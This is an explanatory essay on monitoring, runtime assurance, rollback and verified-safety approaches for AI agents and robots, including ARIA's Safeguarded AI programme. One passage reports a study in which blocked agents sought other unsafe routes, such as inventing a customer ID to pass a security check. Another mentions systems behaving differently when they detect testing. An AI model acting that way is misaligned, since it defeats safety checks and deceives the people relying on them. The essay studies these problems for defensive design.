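*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) separated planning from execution on 104 tasks on live websites. Even with plans based on human annotations, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. In 10.4% of its failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times, the same way Shakey could get stuck in front of a shut door.

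One round of replanning helped gpt-5-nano considerably but Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. The new plans from gpt-5-nano were less like the human ones, but the agent completed more of the steps in them, probably because it had now seen the websites. The execution monitor, which judged whether each step had worked, was also gpt-5-nano, so when gpt-5-nano was the agent, it was checking its own work.

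All three were small, inexpensive models, so these rates don't apply to the strongest models of late 2026. More recently, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Agentic Robots* that GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot arm and adjusted its movements in response to what happened, without any training for the tasks. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 tasks, while the best specially trained system in the comparison succeeded in 19.34%. The figure is for whole tasks, so it doesn't show how often the model recovered from a failure.

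Other benchmarks introduce surprises in different ways. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes 300 cases with broken tools. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) reveals hidden constraints after the model has proposed a plan. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the environment changes between tasks without notice, so an agent has to work out which earlier lessons still apply.

### What happens after a block

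An agent that notices a problem, or has an action blocked, still needs another way to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues summarise a study of customer-service agents in which the monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents looked for another unsafe route, such as inventing a customer's identification number to get past a security check. The study's term for this problem is the "verifier tax". Each new attempt also gives the monitor another chance to miss an unsafe action, as Wan and colleagues warned about repeated proposals.

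Dantas and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that these failures happen because models rarely see blocked actions during training. A block would then put a model in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes, and those mistakes would lead to even less familiar situations. In the worst case, the number of mistakes would grow with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long could have four times as many mistakes.

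The evidence for the verifier tax comes from one study of two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest rating, the same rating they give to seven of the nine main claims they assessed. Other systems in the survey did better. Agent-C prevents the model from generating a forbidden call and has it generate a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, this raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%.

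Agent-C replaces only one action at a time. Dantas and colleagues found no system that responded to a violation by producing a new sequence of steps that satisfied all the rules. They did their main search in May 2026, before Soteria, which partly fills this gap. After a block, Soteria's agent can return to the remaining steps of a plan that Dafny has already verified. If none of those steps is suitable, the model has to choose its next calls without a verified plan, and the monitor checks each call but not what the calls will lead to. Soteria writes and verifies a new plan when the customer sends another message, but not in response to a block.

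### What can a software agent fall back on?

A car can often stop safely, but a software agent that stops may leave a job half done, so the order of its steps matters as much as its fallback. For example, a customer may want to move to a later flight. If the agent cancels the old booking first and the later flight then sells out, the customer has no seat, and stopping does not help. If the agent first books the later flight with free cancellation, it can give up either booking, so it can back out at any point.

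*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own information, which a program can always restore to an earlier version, from the changes the agent has made in the world. Some of those changes have no remedy, or only one that costs too much:

| Action | What can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Nothing to reverse | A privacy breach, if the agent had no right to read it |
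| Change a record | Restore the old value | Decisions that people made using the wrong value |
| Spend money | Ask for a refund | Fees, delays or a refusal |
| Send a message | Send a correction | The recipient still has the information |

Several systems prepare the reversal in advance. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has the language model write a compensating action for each step when it creates the plan, and carries these out in reverse order if something fails. POLAR itself looks for a way to reverse an action before the agent takes it and, according to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), blocks the action if its reversibility is too low. This resembles the Simplex rule of allowing a command only if the backup could still recover afterwards. But the version of POLAR its developers tested checks the present state and does not simulate the full state after the action. For example, a refund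 that is available now may no longer be available after the agent uses the ticket.

Other systems return to a saved checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's working memory and its environment, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can avoid repeating it. This suits programming in a sandbox, where the environment is a set of files, but it can't unsend an email. Restoring a checkpoint can even lead an agent to repeat a real payment if the restored memory doesn't include the first one, so some systems keep a separate record of irreversible actions.

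*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was rarer still. The vast majority of systems kept no link between a record and the decisions based on it, so they couldn't identify which decisions needed repair if the record later proved false.

An agent can also hand the problem to a person, but this works only if enough people are available. In the retail tests, Opus without Soteria transferred 23 of the 114 customers. At that rate, a company with 10,000 requests a day would need staff for about 2,000 of them, and a faulty tool could suddenly raise that number, as the power cut did for Waymo.

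So no single fallback suits every action. An agent can usually undo a change to a record if it saves the old value and acts quickly. It should put off payments and messages until it has checked everything else. For large sums or confidential information, it should save a draft and wait for a person's approval, since stopping before then does little more than delay the task.

### Safe at every step, but failing the task

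A series of individually safe actions can still make the goal impossible. Suppose an agent has £500 to book a trip and may spend up to £300 on any one item. It spends £280 on a flight and £150 on a concert, both within the limit, which leaves £70 for a hotel that costs £120. A monitor that checks each payment separately would not detect the problem.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) study this problem with simulated cars. A car has to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its destination within a budget. They insert faults into the high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint. Their decision module simulates each command several steps ahead and accepts it only if the car would stay safe and could still complete the mission in every predicted state. Otherwise, a backup controller keeps the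 car in its lane and slows it down.

| Protection | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 44% | 0% |
| Mission rules, checking only the current state | 44% | 41% |
| Mission rules and driving safety, looking ahead | 73% | 59% |

Each figure comes from 108 runs, and all but the zeros have a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points. The monitor in the third row detected many of the faults, but often too late to save the mission, which shows why looking ahead matters.

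The method combines execution monitoring and runtime assurance, because it checks both safety and whether the goal can still be reached. However, the planner in the main experiments followed fixed rules, and none of the tests used a language model. Predicting a car's position a few seconds ahead is also much easier than predicting whether a hotel will still have rooms tomorrow. For a software agent, the approach is most promising for things that are simple to track, such as money, deadlines and required approvals.

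### Is one layer of checks enough?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Its example is a care robot that must visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water to anyone who needs it.

Before the robot sets off, a first layer can check the plan against the request and the rules, such as not disturbing people during rest hours. It can't detect that staff have just closed room 15 for a medical procedure. A second layer checks the surroundings when the robot is about to act, and cancels the visit to that room. Neither layer can determine whether the robot will brake in time for someone who steps into the corridor, so a third has to monitor its movements continuously.

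Each layer relies on the one before it, and each layer's guarantee holds only with some probability. If each layer works 95% of the time when the previous ones have worked, all three work about 86% of the time (0.95³). Adding layers covers more kinds of failure, but each layer has to be very reliable for the whole system to be reliable.

The timing argument is convincing, but it supports checking at three stages more strongly than it supports having three separate components. One program could run all three checks, and Bensalem and colleagues would count this as the same structure in a less visible form. The third layer matters less for an agent that only sends emails or edits records, because it has no moving body to control. Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's runs, which are not independent, and how to keep the guarantees valid as conditions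 change.

The first two stages do apply to software agents, and Soteria covers them unevenly. It checks the plan and each call against written rules, but it gets information about the world only from the tools the agent happens to call. Even a complete set of stages can't enforce a rule that nobody has written. Barke and Murali describe an agent that is allowed to read an email and then reply to it. If the agent leaks a password between the two steps, a monitor that checks only whether a reply follows a read will find no violation. They suggest forbidding everything the rules do not expressly allow. This would stop the leak but also block every harmless action the designers had not thought of.

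## How should effort be divided between checking a plan and watching it run?

Validating a plan in advance shows that if a set of assumptions A holds, the plan has some property P, such as reaching its goal or never breaking a safety rule. In the errand with the box, for example, A includes the door being open, and P is the box reaching room 3. Validation doesn't show that A is true, so an execution monitor tests A while the plan runs, and a fallback, such as a new plan or a backup controller, is used if A turns out to be false.

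Validation does not check assumptions that are missing from the model. Monitoring misses assumptions that no sensor can test, and it may detect a failure too late for any response. The fallback has assumptions of its own and usually achieves less than P. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car whose main system must follow a full rulebook, while its backup has to follow only a smaller core of safety rules. The backup's model also makes weaker assumptions about the road. This matters because a backup that relied on the failed assumption would fail too.

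None of this helps if P is badly chosen. If P is "the robot never touches anyone", the robot can park across a fire exit without setting off an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simple stand-in for harm may work well in ordinary situations, but a capable planner can find plans that satisfy it and still hurt someone. P therefore has to be more accurate as planners improve. People have to look for these gaps themselves, and AI can help by generating situations in which two proposed versions of P give different results.

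The conditional is also useful during execution. If the proof is sound and P fails, some assumption in A must be false, even if no monitor was checking it. A robot that reaches room 3 without the box has evidence that its model is wrong somewhere.

### Why not prepare for everything?

Checking one plan from a known starting state is easy. A plan with 20 actions needs only 20 rounds of testing preconditions and updating the state. Finding a plan is much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means a computer can do it with a moderate amount of memory, but no known method is fast in every case.

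Preparing for every contingency is harder still. If actions have uncertain effects, finding a plan that is certain to work can take exponential time even when the robot can always see the whole state. Jussi Rintanen proved in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) that it can take doubly exponential time if the robot sees only part of the state. The planner then must track the set of states the robot might be in. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states, so five facts give 32 states and more than 4 billion sets.

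A robot that replans avoids most of this work because it plans again after seeing which contingency occurred. If ten doors might each be locked, an advance plan may have to allow for 1,024 combinations, but the robot will meet only one. These are worst-case results, and many real problems are easier, but they are another reason to prepare in advance mainly for dead ends.

A plan is still worth checking before it runs. Testing it against the model takes little effort compared with finding it, even when the planner is unreliable.

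### What a monitor cannot enforce

No monitor can enforce every property, however good its sensors are. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. For example, a monitor can enforce "the robot never enters room 4" by halting the robot at the door.

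A monitor can never prove that the robot has violated the requirement "the box eventually reaches room 3", because even after an hour without a delivery, the robot might still deliver the box. Halting the robot would only ensure that the box never arrived. If the box has to arrive within ten minutes, a monitor can detect that the robot has missed the deadline, but it can't prevent the delay. A validator can check both requirements before the plan runs by computing where the plan leaves the box and how long it takes, provided that the model is right.

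Research on monitorability examines whether a monitor can reach a verdict, even if it can't enforce anything. For "the box is eventually delivered", a monitor can confirm success when the box arrives but can never confirm failure. For "the robot keeps returning to its charger for ever", it can confirm neither success nor failure, because any finite run could continue in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it. This second property is not monitorable under a definition that goes back to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks (2006). A proof done before the run can still settle it, for example by showing that every loop in the robot's program includes a visit to the charger and that every action finishes.

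Other properties depend on more than one run. Suppose a hospital robot's route must not reveal which rooms are occupied. Whether the route reveals this depends on the routes the robot would have taken if other rooms had been occupied, which a monitor that observes a single run cannot see.

Execution monitors can protect goals despite these limits because they use the model to predict whether the plan will reach its goal from facts they can check now. In PLANEX, the reasoning that linked those facts to the goal was done beforehand and captured in kernels, so the monitor's results were only as reliable as the model used in that reasoning.

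Runtime monitoring also has practical limits. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that some verified properties depend on physical states that no sensor measures, and that others take too long to evaluate while the machine is running.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a plan has one important assumption, which is false 5% of the time. If it is false and nobody intervenes, the loss is 1,000, so the expected loss is 50.

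A monitor adds a loss of 1 to every run. It detects 90% of failures, and 80% of those detections come in time to recover, so it rescues 72% of the runs that would fail. It also raises a false alarm in 2% of the runs where the assumption is true. Each rescue or false alarm triggers a fallback with a loss of 20. If the monitor detects a failure too late, the loss stays at 1,000.

An advance check costs 5 and removes 60% of the false assumptions, which reduces their frequency from 5% to 2%.

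| Protection | Failures not rescued | Fallbacks | Cost of monitor and check | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Monitor | 14 | 1.1 | 1 | 16.1 |
| Advance check | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Both | 5.6 | 0.7 | 6 | 12.3 |

With the monitor alone, failures without a successful fallback add 0.05 × 0.28 × 1,000 = 14 to the expected loss. Successful fallbacks add 0.05 × 0.72 × 20 = 0.72, and false alarms add 0.95 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.38.

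The monitor gives a lower expected loss than the check here, but only because most failures are recoverable. If the robot couldn't recover from any of them, the expected loss would be 51.4 with the monitor alone, which is worse than with no protection, and still 25 with the check alone. With these figures, the check is better whenever the monitor would rescue less than about 54% of failures. That proportion can vary within a single plan, so a designer might rely on the monitor while the robot drives between rooms and put the effort into advance checks for the step where it pushes a box down a chute.

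The cost of the check may also fall. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that engineers can reuse good specifications and verification methods for new systems at a much lower cost, but have to repeat thorough testing each time. If one proof covered 100 runs of the plan, the check would cost 0.05 per run and the expected loss with both protections would be 7.3.

The figure of 12.3 for using both assumes that the monitor still rescues 72% of the failures the check misses. This may be false if the check and the monitor use the same model. Suppose the monitor could have rescued every failure that the check prevents. Out of 100 false assumptions, the check removes 60 and the monitor rescues only 12 of the other 40. The total is 72, the same as with the monitor alone. The expected loss is then 20.5, which is 4.4 higher than without the check. In this example, adding the check lowers the expected loss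 only if the monitor rescues at least 53% of the failures the check misses.

Zheng and colleagues describe how such a shared error can arise. If a car's software leaves a pedestrian out of its list of nearby objects, all its later reasoning can be logically correct but based on an incomplete list. A monitor that reads the same list will also miss the pedestrian, but one that uses a separate laser scanner may not. The monitor with the separate scanner can therefore be more useful than one that has a better overall detection rate but misses the same objects as the car's software.

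### What design work can give the monitor

Validation and monitoring also affect each other, because much of what a monitor needs comes from work done before execution. This connection is the basis of Zheng and colleagues' research agenda for machines, such as cars and drones, that use foundation models (the large general-purpose neural networks behind current AI systems). They propose a Simplex design in which the learning-based controller operates the machine only while the assumptions behind its safety argument hold.

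Suppose engineers prove that a drone will land safely if it locates the landing site to within 50 centimetres. They now know which condition to monitor, but the drone can't measure its own error. Its neural network only estimates how uncertain the location is. The engineers therefore run tests and find that the real error starts to exceed 50 centimetres when the uncertainty estimate rises above 30, so they can set the monitor to switch to the backup at that value.

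The 50 comes from a proof and the 30 from a limited set of tests, which may not have included snow. Zheng and colleagues insist on not merging these two kinds of evidence into a single confidence score. If the drone later crashes with an estimate of 25, the engineers know to re-examine the threshold first.

Software design matters as well, because a monitor can test an assumption only if it has the relevant information. If a network reports only "clear landing site", the monitor has little to check. Zheng and colleagues want each component to report how uncertain it is, where its information came from and under what conditions its output is valid, and to be able to report "unknown".

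Designers then use evidence from operation to update the safety argument. An alarm that identifies the failed assumption shows them which part of the argument to revise. If they replace one component, they should have to recheck only the parts that relied on it. Researchers have demonstrated many of the individual techniques, but one of the agenda's open problems is how to combine proofs, test results and operating records into a single argument about a whole machine.

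### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to rely on the same combination to keep much more capable AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can't try every input and the system may behave differently when it detects a test.

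Their alternative has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the terms used above, the world model contains A, the specification is P, and the verifier proves that A implies P.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification; it doesn't have to be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through improvised testing at level 1, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee, because verifiers from that level up can measure how much they have not yet covered.

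Even an untrusted AI system could search for the proof, because a separate program can check the finished proof. That program needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect.

The design includes a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup for systems that can't simply be switched off, such as a moving car. It can also limit how long the AI system runs before it needs a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows why this helps. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

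(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Shorter periods are also easier to verify. However, the verifier has to produce a new proof before each period ends, or the system must move to a safe state.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed building a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with a verified safety proof. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other models would search for the proof and train a controller that was easy to verify. In one sample specification, the controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

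Dalrymple also planned to monitor the sensor readings and estimates that the safety proof relied on, even for a controller that had passed verification. Another option was Black-Box Simplex.

The programme has since cancelled its work on specialised AI models and moved £18 million from it to general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

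ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, and its first applications are in cybersecurity, according to its current web page. Eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, but the first-round projects continue. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

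Software is a sensible place to start, because a program's behaviour depends on fewer unknowns than a power grid's. There is also a good precedent in an American military research programme, where a verified operating-system kernel called seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But proofs about software also rely on physical assumptions, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through hardware weaknesses.

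The revised plan still describes physical systems whose main controller, runtime monitor and backup are certified together, but as a later application. The cancelled funding round was the part of the programme most likely to show how well that combination works in the physical world.

### Objections and replies

The main objection concerns the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because developers have to show that the model matches reality instead of showing that the AI system is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time examining the possible dangers directly.

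Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't show that building the model is the best use of the effort. They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to stop them. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous system only needs to predict enough for one plan to succeed, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's own knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

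A better reply is that the model can be accurate without being precise. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the prediction is true and the machine is safe at any temperature below 50, the proof holds. The drawback, as with robust safe sets, is that a less precise model rules out more harmless actions.

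The dispute over machines that make DNA shows how much depends on the choice of P. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should provably refuse to make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody understands biology well enough to prove that a sequence is safe for humans. Ammann suggests proving something narrower: that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. That requirement would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover a sequence that codes for a poison. Omohundro replies that the machine would only have to refuse any sequence not on a list that a safety board had approved. Engineers could plausibly verify that today, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and no proof would cover its mistakes.

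Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even small language models are far too large to verify. That rules out proofs about the model's internals, but a gatekeeper checks only what the model proposes, as the decision module does in Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the controller, because the proof doesn't have to cover how well the controller performs its task.

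This approach works only where engineers can model the consequences of a proposal. Ammann accepts that it doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular people will do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Power grids and supply chains are better candidates. Many tasks that people now give to language-model agents fall in between. For example, Soteria could prove that a refund followed the airline's written policy, but not that the agent's email wouldn't mislead the customer.

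In a comment on Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is wrong for a conditional guarantee, because the proof shows only that the system is safe if the model's assumptions hold, and somebody still has to find out whether they do. The criticism is fair as an objection to the word "guaranteed", which a reader could easily take to mean that the system is safe whether or not those assumptions hold.
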